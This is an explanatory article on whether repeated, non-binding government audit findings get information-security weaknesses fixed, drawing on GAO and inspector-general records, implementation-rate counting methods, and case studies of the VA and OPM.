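# Do repeated, non-binding audit findings get security weaknesses fixed?

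## What is a non-binding audit finding, and what must its recipient do?

An audit finding is an auditor's statement that a practice or system falls short of a stated standard. A recommendation is the action the auditor proposes in response. In information security, the standard may be a law, a technical norm or the organisation's own policy, and the finding may concern anything from a single server to how a whole department divides responsibility. Most government auditors' recommendations are non-binding, which means the recipient has no legal duty to carry them out, though it may well have a duty to respond to them.

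Remediation means removing a security weakness or reducing it to a level that someone with authority has formally accepted. Whether non-binding findings lead to remediation has mostly been a question about government, because US federal agencies have been audited this way for decades and the results form a long public record. The question now concerns AI companies too, because Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, though these audits have not yet begun.

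### The auditors

Two kinds of auditor produced most of the US record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. An inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator who works within one agency and reports to its head and to Congress.

Inspectors general and GAO both review agencies' security under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), now part of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. Each agency must obtain an independent evaluation of its security programme every year, from its inspector general or an outside auditor the inspector general chooses. The evaluators must test a "representative subset" of the agency's systems, so the evaluation does not cover every system. The results go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. GAO reviews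 security across government from time to time.

OMB also helps set the questions that inspectors general answer. Its *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) gave them until 1 August 2025 to respond. For Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026), an outside firm assessed one small federal body against 20 core and 5 supplemental metrics.

Most other countries have a national audit office similar to GAO. The United Kingdom's National Audit Office and the Australian National Audit Office both report to parliament and recommend changes rather than order them.

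### One finding, from test to repeat

In a hypothetical case, an inspector general's team tests 60 servers at a federal agency in April and finds that 14 lack a security update the vendor released in November. The agency's own policy allows 30 days to install updates.

Auditors conventionally build a finding from four elements, which Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists as criteria, condition, cause and effect. Here, the criteria are the 30-day policy, the condition is the 14 servers, and the effect is that an intruder could get in through a publicly known hole. The cause, which takes longer to establish, is that two offices each believed the other was doing the patching.

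In the *Conducting the Engagement* chapter of its auditing standards, GAO sorts such failures by where the control broke down. If the agency had no patching rule, the fault would be in design. If it had a sound rule but nobody put it in place on these servers, the fault would be in implementation. If a patching tool ran every month and failed without anyone noticing, the fault would be in operation.

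Identifying the cause also separates two findings that look like one. The missing update on 14 identifiable servers is a system finding, which an administrator could fix in an afternoon. The confusion over who patches is a programme finding, a fault in how the organisation runs security as a whole. If nobody settles who is responsible for patching, more servers will miss updates next year.

The auditors normally show the agency a draft before publishing. OMB expects the comment period for GAO's drafts to last 7 to 30 days. Another section of the U.S. Code requires GAO to state in the final report any significant change it made because of the agency's comments, and to give its reasons. An agency that thinks the auditors misread a scan should say so at this stage.

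The final report comes out on 1 July with two recommendations: to patch the servers and to assign responsibility for patching in writing. A finding can also come without a recommendation, so anyone who counts only recommendations will miss it. For example, the National Archives' inspector general (NARA OIG) issued a *Management Alert* about vulnerabilities that penetration testers had found during a fiscal 2026 audit, and the alert's public page lists no recommendations.

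The government-wide rule on audit follow-up is OMB's Circular A-50, which OMB (2024) rewrote for the first time since 1982. Under it, an agency's management must respond to a finding in writing. If management agrees, it must set out its planned corrective actions, where appropriate, with dates. If it disagrees, it must explain why and, if the dispute is about the law, give the legal basis.

The circular counts an inspector general's recommendation as "resolved" once the auditor and agency agree on what to do or, if they don't agree, once management makes its decision, which may be that no action is necessary. A GAO recommendation counts as resolved when the agency sends its reply to Congress and GAO. Agencies generally have 180 days to resolve a recommendation. The invented agency could therefore resolve both recommendations by 28 December without changing any of its systems.

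The later stage is called "final action". *Data Definitions*, a page on Oversight.gov, the inspectors general's shared website, defines it as the completion of all the actions that management has concluded are necessary, so even this stage is measured against management's own judgment.

If the agency agrees to both recommendations, it enters the weaknesses in its plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a running list of known security weaknesses that gives the work to do, the resources needed and the planned completion dates for each. The legal basis for the list is a clause of FISMA that requires every agency to have a process for planning, carrying out and documenting "remedial action" on deficiencies, but the clause sets no deadline. The agency picks its own dates, and an entry can stay on the list for a long time if nobody ranks the entries by risk. In *Cybersecurity* (2019), a review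 of 23 agencies, GAO recommended that several departments, including Agriculture and Commerce, change their policies to require risk assessments to inform which entries come first.

Closure is the administrative step of marking a recommendation as done, and it may or may not rest on a test. GAO was strict about closing one recommendation from that 2019 review, which called for the Department of Energy to write a cybersecurity risk strategy with certain elements. The department produced a plan in March 2022, but GAO found that it did not discuss in detail how much risk the organisation would tolerate. GAO kept the recommendation open until an updated plan arrived in May 2025, almost six years after the original report.

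The proof in that case was a document, which is reasonable when the recommendation was to write one. The patching recommendation is different because it concerns servers. An auditor could close it based on a manager's email, a screenshot, or a retest (a new technical test of whether the weakness still exists). Circular A-50 sets only a loose requirement: the agency's follow-up official "should coordinate with the IG, as appropriate" to confirm that the reported action has happened.

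The following spring the auditors return. Part of their job is to check on old findings. *General, Field Work, and Reporting Standards for Attestation Engagements*, a chapter in the 2007 edition of GAO's standards, already told auditors to do this. An audit that does so is called a follow-up audit. But the evaluators test only a subset of systems, and this year's subset may include none of last year's 14 servers. Suppose it includes nine others, all missing updates because the two offices never settled who was responsible. This is a repeat finding, meaning one that an earlier audit of the same organisation had already made in substance. Repeat findings can make up most of a report. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to ExecutiveGov, only two of the 19 recommendations in a recent audit were new.

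The agency patched the original servers and closed the first recommendation, but the second is still open. Its implementation rate, the share of recommendations counted as carried out by a given date, is 50%, even though the weakness has returned.

### Five degrees of duty

"Non-binding" covers quite different situations, and what the recipient owes the auditor ranges from nothing to something close to obedience.

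Some GAO recommendations impose no duty to act. In *B-207783* (1983), GAO's assistant general counsel answered a letter asking whether anybody had to comply with GAO's recommendations. Some recommendations propose new legislation to Congress, which may act on them or ignore them, and no deadline applies.

Agencies must reply, but counsel was plain that the law does not require them to comply. Section 720 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires a written statement on the action they have taken or planned. The agency must send it to GAO, the two main oversight committees of Congress and any committee with jurisdiction over the programme within 180 days of the report. It must also send a statement to the appropriations committees with its first budget request after those 180 days. Congress has softened this duty. Until 2017 the statute covered only action "taken", and until 2019 the limit was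 60 days.

GAO has one coercive tool, which the 1983 letter also describes. If GAO finds an improper payment, it can "take an exception", which makes the responsible official personally liable for the money unless the agency can justify the payment. Counsel added that GAO seldom used this power. It applies only to payments, so GAO can't use it to make an agency fix a security weakness such as an unpatched server.

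A third duty is to submit an action plan. The Commerce Department's *Audit and Evaluation Resolution Timeline* (2022), an internal rule, gives the audited part of the department 60 days from the inspector general's final report to do so. The inspector general then has until day 75 to agree or disagree with the plan. If the inspector general disagrees, more talks follow, and a decision is due by day 105. This duty is stricter than having to reply within 180 days, because the deadline is much shorter and the inspector general judges the plan before anyone carries it out.

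The fourth degree is a duty to report progress where outsiders can see it. The U.S. Congress' *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019), usually called the GAO-IG Act, requires agencies to list old recommendations in the budget justification they send to Congress each year. The list covers public GAO recommendations that have been open for at least a year, and inspector general recommendations of the same age on which the agency has not taken final action. The agency must give "a detailed justification" for any GAO recommendation it has decided against, and a timeline for any inspector general recommendation it plans to act on.

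The one-year threshold delays disclosure. The President's budget is due in early February, so a recommendation made in July 2025 is too recent for the February 2026 list and first appears in February 2027, nineteen months after the report. By then, the next yearly FISMA evaluation will be over. Agencies also vary in how much they disclose. In *Audit Recommendations*, GAO reviewed the lists for fiscal 2024 and found that some agencies described what they had done and planned to do, while others wrote only that a recommendation was "open" or "in progress".

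The agency can meet any of these four duties and still leave the 14 servers unpatched. Only the fifth, a duty to fix, requires it to patch them, and that duty comes from the Department of Homeland Security, not from auditors. The department can issue a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code defines as a "compulsory direction to an agency". An early directive from 2015, which GAO later reviewed, gave agencies 30 days to deal with critical vulnerabilities on their internet-facing systems.

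### When the standard is law and the advice is not

The agency must still meet federal security standards. Under FISMA, the same law in Title 44 that requires the yearly evaluation, senior officials must set security levels in accordance with standards that the government issues under a separate statute. If those standards require timely patching, the agency was already in breach in December, months before the inspector general's team ran its scan, and its reply to the report does not change that. The recommendation is one auditor's idea of how to comply, and the agency may instead choose another fix that meets the standard equally well.

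The legal duty is flexible, though. The same passage requires officials to "cost-effectively reduce risks to an acceptable level", and somebody has to decide what is acceptable, so an official could honestly refuse to act on a finding.

The servers might be on an isolated network and due to be retired in October, so a responsible official could formally accept three months of risk and spend the staff time elsewhere. Or the update might break an old program that pays out benefits and would take two years to replace. Trade-offs like this are common. In GAO's 2019 review, 19 of the 23 agencies named competing priorities between operations and cybersecurity as a challenge, and all 23 had trouble hiring and keeping key security managers.

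Recommendations can also become outdated. GAO had 39 priority recommendations outstanding for the Department of Homeland Security in May 2025. ExecutiveGov reports that the department has since carried out five and that GAO has withdrawn two as no longer valid. Auditors can make mistakes too. Some vendors repair old software without changing its version number, so a scanner that reads only the number will wrongly flag a safe machine.

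An unimplemented recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a weakness went unfixed, and a 100% implementation rate would be a slightly odd target. But a negligent agency would also write "we accept the risk", and a reader can tell a considered decision from neglect only if the acceptance includes a name, a reason and preferably an end date. GAO's auditing standards sensibly allow management either to correct a deficiency that auditors have reported or to assess it and conclude that it needs no correction, but treat a failure to do either as a control deficiency in its own right. Under the GAO-IG Act, an agency that refuses a GAO recommendation must still list it and justify the refusal to Congress with each year's budget, even after GAO has marked the recommendation "closed, unimplemented".

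## How many recommendations are carried out, and are the weaknesses then gone?

US federal agencies eventually carry out about three-quarters of what GAO recommends. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77% of its fiscal 2020 recommendations by the end of fiscal 2025, short of GAO's 80% target. The 77% covers everything GAO audits, including student loans and warships, so it is only a baseline for security recommendations.

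The rate varies considerably between departments. It is 86% for Homeland Security, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), one of the letters GAO sends to department heads about its most pressing advice. For the Defense Department it is 67%, according to Legis1. Despite its high rate, Homeland Security still had 507 open recommendations from GAO's public reports alone in July 2026.

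The 77% is higher than the 70% that GAO reported a year earlier because GAO now checks on recommendations after five years instead of four. Both figures are for recommendations made in fiscal 2020. GAO changed the window because agencies keep working after the fourth year. In its past data, the fifth year added four percentage points on average, and for the 2020 recommendations it added seven. If anything, agencies have slowed down, since the rate GAO reported in fiscal 2020 was 77% after only four years. GAO attributes this to problems becoming more complex and more often involving several agencies.

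Some recommendations are carried out long after the window for GAO's yearly rate has closed. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Department of Education set minimum hours for student-loan call centres, and the department did so in October 2024. OMB took from October 2014 to January 2025 to add tax breaks to an inventory of federal programmes. GAO's yearly rate counts both as failures, although GAO lists them among its achievements for fiscal 2025. A ten-year wait for a better inventory is tolerable, but a much shorter delay in patching a server can be dangerous because an intruder may need only a day to break in.

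### The cybersecurity totals

The rate is higher for cybersecurity alone. GAO (2026) wrote in an April blog post that it had made about 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and that agencies had acted on about 3,300, or a little over 82%. GAO's cybersecurity topic page gives a total of over 4,400 recommendations, with more than 730 not fully implemented as of February 2026, which puts the implemented share at about 83%. The totals differ perhaps because the blog post rounds loosely.

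Two years earlier, GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2024) reported a much smaller total of 1,610 recommendations since 2010. Agencies had implemented 1,043 of them (65%) by May 2024.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that the smaller count covers only public reports. GAO also writes restricted reports, because publishing an agency's weaknesses would help attackers. For example, it issued a sensitive version of a review of supply-chain risks in October 2020, two months before the public version. The blog post also mentions a single review of the State Department that led to "hundreds of recommendations". The public count has only 839 recommendations on federal systems, for all agencies over fourteen years, so it seems unlikely to include all of State's.

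Subtracting the public count from the blog post's total leaves about 2,390 other recommendations, of which agencies had carried out roughly 2,260, or 94%. The 94% is probably too high, because the counts are almost two years apart and agencies will have finished some of the public recommendations in between. But the public rate changes slowly. For the two largest groups of public recommendations combined, it was about 68% in both December 2022 and May 2024. So the restricted recommendations very probably raise the overall rate.

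The recommendations that outsiders can't read, and so can't check, may well be the narrower, more technical ones, closer to "patch these 14 servers" than to "assign responsibility for patching". If so, most of the good news in the 82% comes from them.

### Why one headline was 40% and another could have been 80%

In January 2023 GAO published two reports, twelve days apart, that seem to contradict each other. The first, *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series*, reported that agencies had yet to implement about 190 of 335 public recommendations ("nearly 60%" on the report's summary page). IT Brew, a technology news site, ran the story under the headline *Federal agencies only followed 40% of GAO cybersecurity recommendations* and gave the number outstanding as 201, which is exactly 60% of 335.

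The headline was wrong about what GAO had counted, because the 335 recommendations covered only national strategy and oversight. The second report, GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series* (2023), covered 712 recommendations on securing federal systems and information. Nearly 21% of them were outstanding, or about 150 according to the passage quoted in Industrial Cyber's *GAO finds challenges in protecting federal systems and information*. Across both reports, 68% of the recommendations had been implemented.

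The strategy group of recommendations covered a national cybersecurity strategy, global supply chain risks, the shortage of security staff, and emerging technologies such as AI and internet-connected devices. For example, GAO recommended that the National Security Council work with other federal bodies to add goals, performance measures and resource information to the government's strategy documents.

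The systems group, which was less technical than its name suggests, covered government-wide security initiatives, agencies' own security programmes and the response to incidents. GAO had asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, to set completion dates for its reorganisation after finding that CISA had finished only 37 of 94 planned tasks. It had also asked OMB to write clearer instructions for inspectors general. Both recommendations concern how programmes are run, but one agency is clearly responsible for each.

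Responsibility was less clear in the strategy group. GAO had addressed its advice on the staff shortage to OMB and the Department of Homeland Security, but in 2022 responsibility for acting on it passed to the new Office of the National Cyber Director. That office later disagreed with a GAO recommendation to estimate the costs of the initiatives in the national strategy that warranted an estimate, saying that OMB's rules restrict the disclosure of future budget plans. GAO didn't accept this, and the recommendation was still open in May 2024.

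Agencies' lower rate of carrying out strategy recommendations may come largely from one review rather than from a general neglect of strategy. GAO's supply-chain review made 145 recommendations to 23 agencies, and 130 were still open two years later. GAO does not state whether the 145 are among the 335. If they are, that review supplied about two-thirds of the open recommendations in the strategy group, and agencies had carried out 68% of the group's other recommendations.

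The gap had narrowed by May 2024. The table shows GAO's public recommendations since 2010 in each of its four areas, with rates calculated from GAO's counts.

| Area | Recommendations | Implemented by May 2024 | Implementation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and oversight | 396 | 226 | 57% |
| Federal systems and information | 839 | 618 | 74% |
| Critical infrastructure | 126 | 62 | 49% |
| Privacy and sensitive data | 249 | 137 | 55% |

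Agencies carry out the smallest share of recommendations on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants. Private companies and local governments own much of this infrastructure, so the federal agency that receives a recommendation often can't do the work on its own. When GAO asked four departments to measure how well their programmes were protecting connected devices in these sectors, officials pointed out that they rely on information operators give voluntarily.

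Between the two counts, agencies carried out about 56 more of the recommendations in the systems group, but the group's rate fell from 79% to 74% because GAO had added 127 new ones, some of them very recent. In December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had not fully set up event logging, the record of activity that investigators need after a break-in, and asked 19 of them to do so. Five months later none had, and all of those recommendations counted against the rate.

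### Following one year's recommendations, or counting the pool

An implementation rate depends heavily on how the auditor counts. Suppose auditors give a department 100 recommendations every year. Of each year's 100, the department has carried out 20 after one year, 40 after two, 60 after three, 70 after four and 77 after five. The auditors then drop the remaining 23. An auditor who follows one year's recommendations for five years gets a rate of 77%, the same as GAO's government-wide figure.

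Another auditor instead counts old and new recommendations together. On 1 January the department has 210 recommendations left over from the past four years, and it receives 100 new ones. During the year it carries out 77 of the 310, a rate of 25%.

Those two paragraphs describe the same department. The five-year rate measures whether it eventually acts on recommendations, but an attacker would care more about how much work is unfinished now, which the pool of open recommendations comes closer to measuring.

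In one count by the Defense Department's inspector general, the department had closed 200 of 530 cybersecurity recommendations, or 38%. In a later count, it had closed 197 of 656, or 30%. The rate fell because the total grew by 126 while the number closed barely changed. If the 656 included the 330 left open in the first count, the other 326 were new, so recommendations were arriving faster than the department was closing them. Neither percentage conflicts with the 67% in GAO's letter, because GAO followed a different set of recommendations for five years.

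GAO calculates its cybersecurity totals by another method, counting all recommendations since 2010. With this method, the percentage carried out tends to rise over time, because recent, unfinished recommendations make up a smaller and smaller part of the total. The invented department would score 62% after eight years and 70% after sixteen with no change in its behavior.

In August 2018, about 1,000 of GAO's more than 3,000 cybersecurity recommendations were outstanding, so agencies had carried out roughly two-thirds. Some of the rise to 83% by 2026 is just ageing. But the number outstanding also fell to about 730, even as GAO added some 1,400 new recommendations. Ageing can't explain that fall, because the invented department never reduces its backlog. Agencies have carried out many of GAO's cybersecurity recommendations since 2018, at least on paper.

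The published rate can also miss quick repairs. GAO often shares its recommendations during an audit so that agencies can start fixing problems right away. If an agency fixes a weakness before the report comes out and GAO drops the recommendation, the rate doesn't count that repair.

### Do targets favour easy recommendations?

Audit offices use these rates to judge themselves as well as the agencies they audit. The Australian National Audit Office aims for agencies to agree to 90% of its recommendations and to implement 70% within 24 months. GAO aims for 80% to be implemented within five years.

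An auditor could meet such targets without making anyone safer, by choosing what to recommend. At the rates in GAO's two January 2023 reports, an office would score 61% if it split its recommendations equally between strategy and federal systems, and 75% if it put nine-tenths of them into federal systems. An auditor could also raise the score through wording, because "review the patching policy" is much easier to finish than "replace the system that can't be patched". Australia's agreement target gives auditors a further reason to weaken recommendations that an agency dislikes, and a repair that needs three years would miss its 24-month limit.

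There is little sign that GAO inflates its implementation rate. The rate did not reach 80% in any year from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025, which would be surprising if GAO were choosing easy recommendations. It kept the recommendation on cost estimates open over the National Cyber Director's objection. GAO also gives no credit for partial implementation, so an agency that has finished nine-tenths of a hard job counts the same as one that has done nothing. Extending the window from four years to five made the rate look better, but GAO disclosed this and still reported missing its target.

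Easy recommendations can still be good ones. Installing an update may take an afternoon and close the hole an intruder would have used. But a single percentage gives this the same weight as correcting a policy document. Publishing rates by subject, as GAO did in 2024, helps a little, and publishing them by severity would help more, though that might reveal too much about restricted findings.

### From closed to fixed

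The figures so far count closed recommendations. Before GAO closes one, its staff must verify and document that the agency's reported actions are adequate, and a senior executive reviews each recommendation that staff report as implemented. To verify the actions, staff may interview officials, obtain documents, check the agency's databases or ask its inspector general. None of this requires a retest, so a closure is better evidence that a department has written a strategy than that a security weakness is gone.

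The inspectors general's yearly ratings are a rough cross-check. For fiscal 2022, they judged the security programmes of 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies ineffective, and no more than eight agencies passed in any year from 2017 to 2022. Yet by May 2024 agencies had carried out 74% of GAO's public recommendations on federal systems. Evidently an agency can carry out many recommendations and still have a security programme that its own inspector general considers ineffective.

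The ratings are crude, however. They allowed only two grades, "effective" and "not effective", so an agency could improve for years and still be rated "not effective". GAO criticized the two-grade scale and said that inspectors general applied OMB's unclear guidance inconsistently.

A retest shows more directly whether a weakness is gone. Few retests are published, and auditors tend to retest where they expect problems, so the cases below don't show how often closed recommendations in general have fixed the underlying weakness.

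GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review of how the Defense Department protects its weapons against hacking, describes a system that was tested again after an earlier assessment had found 20 vulnerabilities. The programme had corrected only one of them. Officials told GAO that they had worked out a solution but that for some reason it had not been implemented, which they blamed on contractor error.

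That is a repair rate of 5%, but only for a single system that GAO picked as an illustration. Nobody acted on the other 19 vulnerabilities, but GAO didn't claim that anybody had marked them as closed, so the case doesn't prove that the paperwork was false. GAO made no recommendations in the report, so the case doesn't affect GAO's implementation rate.

In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general published a broader follow-up on weaknesses found by the department's red teams, authorised attackers who test an organisation's defences by trying to get past them. It found that parts of the department had not consistently fixed the weaknesses or entered the unfixed ones in their lists of known weaknesses, the POA&Ms. The missing entries may be the more worrying finding for anyone who relies on official counts, because a weakness that isn't on the list is never counted as overdue.

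In 2014 the Australian National Audit Office examined seven agencies and found that none fully complied with four mandatory security measures, two of which concerned patching. Its *Cybersecurity Follow-up Audit* (2017) re-examined the tax office, the immigration department and the Department of Human Services. All three had assured a parliamentary committee that they would comply, but only Human Services had done so.

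## Why do the same security findings return year after year?

In the Australian follow-up, auditors returned only once. Auditors return to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) every year, so we can track how long individual recommendations stay open. VA's inspector general hires an accounting firm, CliftonLarsonAllen, to do the yearly FISMA audit.

For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit firm tested 49 systems at 23 facilities and made 23 recommendations, 21 of which repeated or reworded earlier ones. The previous audit had made 25 recommendations. The auditors removed four of those, but merged two of the four into other recommendations. VA had therefore satisfied the auditors on only two of the 25, which concerned monitoring contractors' systems and detecting unauthorised scans of its network.

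VA had fewer open recommendations the following year. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (July 2026), the auditors closed six recommendations, carried over 17 and added two. The department rejected all 19.

### How old are the recommendations?

The auditors label each recommendation as new, a repeat or a "modified repeat", but don't say in which year they first made it. Of the 17 recommendations carried over, 16 were already repeats in fiscal 2024, so they date from the fiscal 2023 audit or earlier. The other, on using automated tools to keep unapproved software off VA's devices, was new in fiscal 2024.

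Some of the problems are probably much older. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, points out that the same firm complained in 2019 of "an overall inconsistent implementation of the security program". The firm used almost the same words in 2026.

The labels can mislead in both directions. One of the two "new" recommendations in fiscal 2025 was that VA promptly disable the accounts of departing staff. The auditors had reported a year earlier that many former users still had working accounts, but had not made a separate recommendation about it. The recommendation is new but the finding is a repeat, so at least 18 of the 19 recommendations concern weaknesses that VA already knew about.

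A repeat finding can also be one that has been partly fixed. In fiscal 2024 the auditors recommended that VA keep three kinds of security document up to date, including risk assessments. A year later they dropped risk assessments from the list, presumably because VA had brought them up to date, but the recommendation still counts as open.

The six closures are hard to interpret. The auditors justify each one by saying they did not note the issues during the fiscal 2025 assessment. But they tested only 24 systems at 11 facilities that year, about half as many as the year before, so they had fewer chances to notice the issues.

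One of the six recommendations was that VA track all known weaknesses in its POA&Ms, including those found in its own security assessments. The auditors write elsewhere in the report that some deficiencies were still missing from the POA&Ms. That sentence also appears in the previous year's report, so it may be left over. The inspector general's cover memo has a similar problem. It attributes the six closures to improvements in contractor monitoring and scan detection, but those improvements had closed two different recommendations a year earlier. VA probably did fix some of the six problems, but the report is poor evidence of how many.

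The audit calendar also produces some repeats. The fiscal 2024 report came out on 18 June 2025, but testing for the next audit had begun in April. VA had about four months between the final report and the end of that testing. Although it had seen a draft earlier, four months is very short for a large department to change how it works, so a finding that repeats once may mean little. The calendar is a much weaker explanation for the 16 recommendations that have now appeared in at least three audits.

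### The department's case

VA had accepted 12 of the 23 recommendations in fiscal 2024 and rejected 11. In April 2026 its deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, rejected all 19 new ones. He wrote that VA did not oppose further improvement, but believed many of the recommended actions were already under way or complete, or did not reflect the current state of its programme. His general objection was that the audit covered only one point in time, while VA monitors its security continuously.

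This objection is strongest on patching. As VA explained, the date in a scan result is when the scanner's maker published the test for a vulnerability. A single scan therefore can't show how long a particular machine has had the vulnerability, or prove that VA missed its own deadline. By its own figures, VA had identified 583 top-priority vulnerabilities so far that fiscal year and had fixed 539 of them, or 92%, within two weeks.

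VA also claimed that it had fixed or formally accepted 99% of the 583, but the categories it listed add up to only 567, leaving 16 unexplained. The letter dates from April 2026, so "fiscal year to date" probably means a period after the auditors had finished testing.

The auditors conceded that their scans could not show how long a vulnerability had been on the network. They still found vulnerabilities that had been public for a long time, including some that attackers were known to have exploited. They suggested that both sides could be right, because VA may be removing vulnerabilities from its machines faster than it updates the standard images, the master copies it uses to set up new machines. A new computer could then have a vulnerability that VA had patched everywhere else months earlier.

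On other points the auditors had better evidence. VA called the risk from its contingency planning low, partly because it requires yearly tests of its recovery plans and sets compliance targets of 85% to 95%. But the data VA gave the auditors for fiscal 2025 showed that 43% of systems had not completed their yearly test. In several other replies, VA relied on tools that were not in use during the audited year, and the auditors reasonably answered that they could not evaluate future capabilities.

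VA and the auditors were closer on independent testing. VA argued that federal standards don't require an independent assessor to check every security control before a system goes into service. The auditors agreed that VA could concentrate on the riskiest systems and controls. But they objected that its independent assessors could examine only a small portion of the systems up for review, and that VA had provided no evidence that it was directing them to where they mattered most.

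Whether VA accepted a recommendation was a poor guide to whether the auditors would close it. VA accepted 12 recommendations in fiscal 2024 and rejected 11. The following year, the auditors closed two of those it had accepted and four of those it had rejected. The numbers are small, but they fit VA's explanation that it often rejects a recommendation because it thinks it has already done the work.

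### 379 of 442, and 20 of 55

In the Strengthening VA Cybersecurity Act of 2022, Congress separately required VA to hire a federally funded research centre to assess five critical systems and the department's overall security programme. VA then had to send Congress a plan to fix the weaknesses found, with a cost estimate and a timeline. VA hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and GAO reviewed the results in December 2025.

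MITRE scanned the five systems, checked how VA had configured them and ran its own test scripts. It reported 442 system findings between September 2023 and February 2024. By October 2024 VA said it had fixed 215 of them, and by July 2025 the total was 379, or 86%.

To assess the programme as a whole, MITRE conducted 45 interviews, imitated the methods of particular attackers on VA's live networks and ran a ransomware exercise at a medical centre. It made 11 findings, which VA turned into 55 actions. By July 2025 VA had completed 20 of those actions, or 36%.

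The programme findings included outdated policies, offices that did not coordinate with each other, and "shadow IT" (technology that staff use without the IT department's knowledge or approval). Fixing any of these takes much more work than patching a server, because several offices have to change their habits and keep to the new ones.

Comparing 86% with 36% somewhat exaggerates the difference, because one figure counts findings and the other counts actions. VA had also given itself until late 2025 or 2026 to finish most of the programme work, so much of it wasn't yet due in July 2025. But some of it was delayed. VA had postponed the finish date for its medical device work from September 2025 to May 2027, and it had completed one of the seven "cyber protection" actions due by June 2025.

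VA also fell behind schedule on fixing the system findings. The table shows the progress VA reported on each system and the target date in the plan it sent to Congress in October 2024. GAO does not name the systems for security reasons.

| System | Findings | Fixed by July 2025 | Target for fixing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 107 | 96 (90%) | December 2025 |
| System 2 | 65 | 33 (51%) | January 2028 |
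| System 3 | 107 | 107 (100%) | March 2025 |
| System 4 | 56 | 47 (84%) | January 2025 |
| System 5 | 107 | 96 (90%) | December 2024 |

Three of the systems had target dates before July 2025, and VA had finished only one. VA's policy is to fix high-risk vulnerabilities within 60 days. By July 2025 it had fixed 27 of the 29 that MITRE found, but the other two had been open for 17 to 21 months. In March 2025, GAO also found a high-risk vulnerability that was 15 months past its planned repair date, and nobody had updated the date.

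These are VA's own figures. GAO reviewed the tracking data, interviewed officials and judged the data reliable enough for its purposes, but it did not describe any retest of the 379 repairs. In fiscal 2024, VA said that 99% of its closed POA&M entries had all the appropriate documents, but the VA Office of Inspector General reported that its contractor had sampled closed entries and found several without adequate proof of a repair. So 86% is best treated as an upper limit.

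The rate may also be higher than an ordinary audit would produce, because Congress had demanded a plan and was following its progress, and VA had estimated that the work would cost $60.8 million. The yearly FISMA findings normally come with neither a special act of Congress nor a plan with a cost estimate.

VA's chief information officer told a House subcommittee in November 2024 that the inspector general had already reported many of MITRE's overall findings in earlier audits. He was defending the department, since MITRE had not found many new problems. But it also means VA had known about many of the problems for some time.

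### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, has a longer documented history of repeat findings. It was also responsible for background investigations for security clearances, so its records were unusually sensitive. Michael Esser, its assistant inspector general for audits, described this history to a House committee in the *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015).

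In fiscal 2007 the auditors reported that OPM lacked IT security policies and procedures. In fiscal 2009 they added that it had no central management to enforce such policies. Each office ran its own systems, and the people in charge of security often had no background in it and were also doing another full-time job. The auditors classed this as a material weakness, their term for a severe deficiency, in every audit through fiscal 2013.

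OPM's director ordered the agency to centralise security in 2012, but progress was slow. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), four professional security officers were covering 17 of the agency's systems two years later, and the director had approved funding for ten more officers. The auditors did not close their 2010 recommendation on centralisation until fiscal 2015.

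That problem was fixed, though slowly. OPM's record on authorisation is more discouraging. Before a federal agency runs a system, it must assess the system's security and formally authorise its use. At the time, OPM had to repeat this every three years for major systems. In fiscal 2010 the auditors found the paperwork incomplete and inconsistent. OPM wrote new procedures and templates and assigned people to oversee the process. By fiscal 2012 the work had improved so much that the auditors dropped the finding.

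Two years later the problem had returned. OPM missed the deadline for 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation in fiscal 2014, which left 11 of its 47 major systems running without a valid authorisation. The paperwork was still of satisfactory quality, but many offices had started too late or had not budgeted for the contractors they needed.

The blame was widely shared. The chief information officer's office was responsible for five of the 11 systems. The inspector general co-owned another, which Esser said OPM used to track whether it had resolved audit recommendations.

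The auditors advised OPM's director to consider shutting down systems without a valid authorisation. The chief information officer's staff replied that managers would keep authorisations current and that there would be "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations", and OPM shut down none of the systems.

Two of the 11 systems were support systems that hosted over 65% of all the systems OPM operated itself, so turning them off would have stopped much of the agency's work. The auditors also suggested, more practically, including security compliance in the performance standards of the officials who owned the systems. As Esser told the committee, these officials faced no consequences when an authorisation lapsed.

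OPM made an old finding worse while fixing its security. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen personal information. Nextgov's *IG Report* put the number of people whose records were taken at 22 million. OPM decided to build an entirely new technical infrastructure and move all its systems there. In April of that year, the chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire before October 2016. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) called this an "extremely poor decision". The auditors warned that up to 23 systems could end up without a thorough security assessment, and they expected the move to take many years.

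In her response to the draft of that audit, Donna Seymour, the chief information officer, said she was proud that her office had closed 77% of the recommendations from fiscal 2007 to 2014. The auditors accepted the number as "technically accurate", but added that OPM had closed the vast majority of those many years earlier. The rate for the two most recent audits was 43%, and 21 of the 27 recommendations in the new report were at least a year old. Like GAO's totals since 2010, a total covering eight years makes an agency's record look better than it is.

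### Did the open findings cause the breach?

Auditors had warned for years that OPM was at increased risk before intruders stole the data. That order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the unfixed weaknesses led to the breach. One obvious possible cause is the login weakness Esser described in testimony. None of the agency's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government identity card, which would have made a stolen password much less useful.

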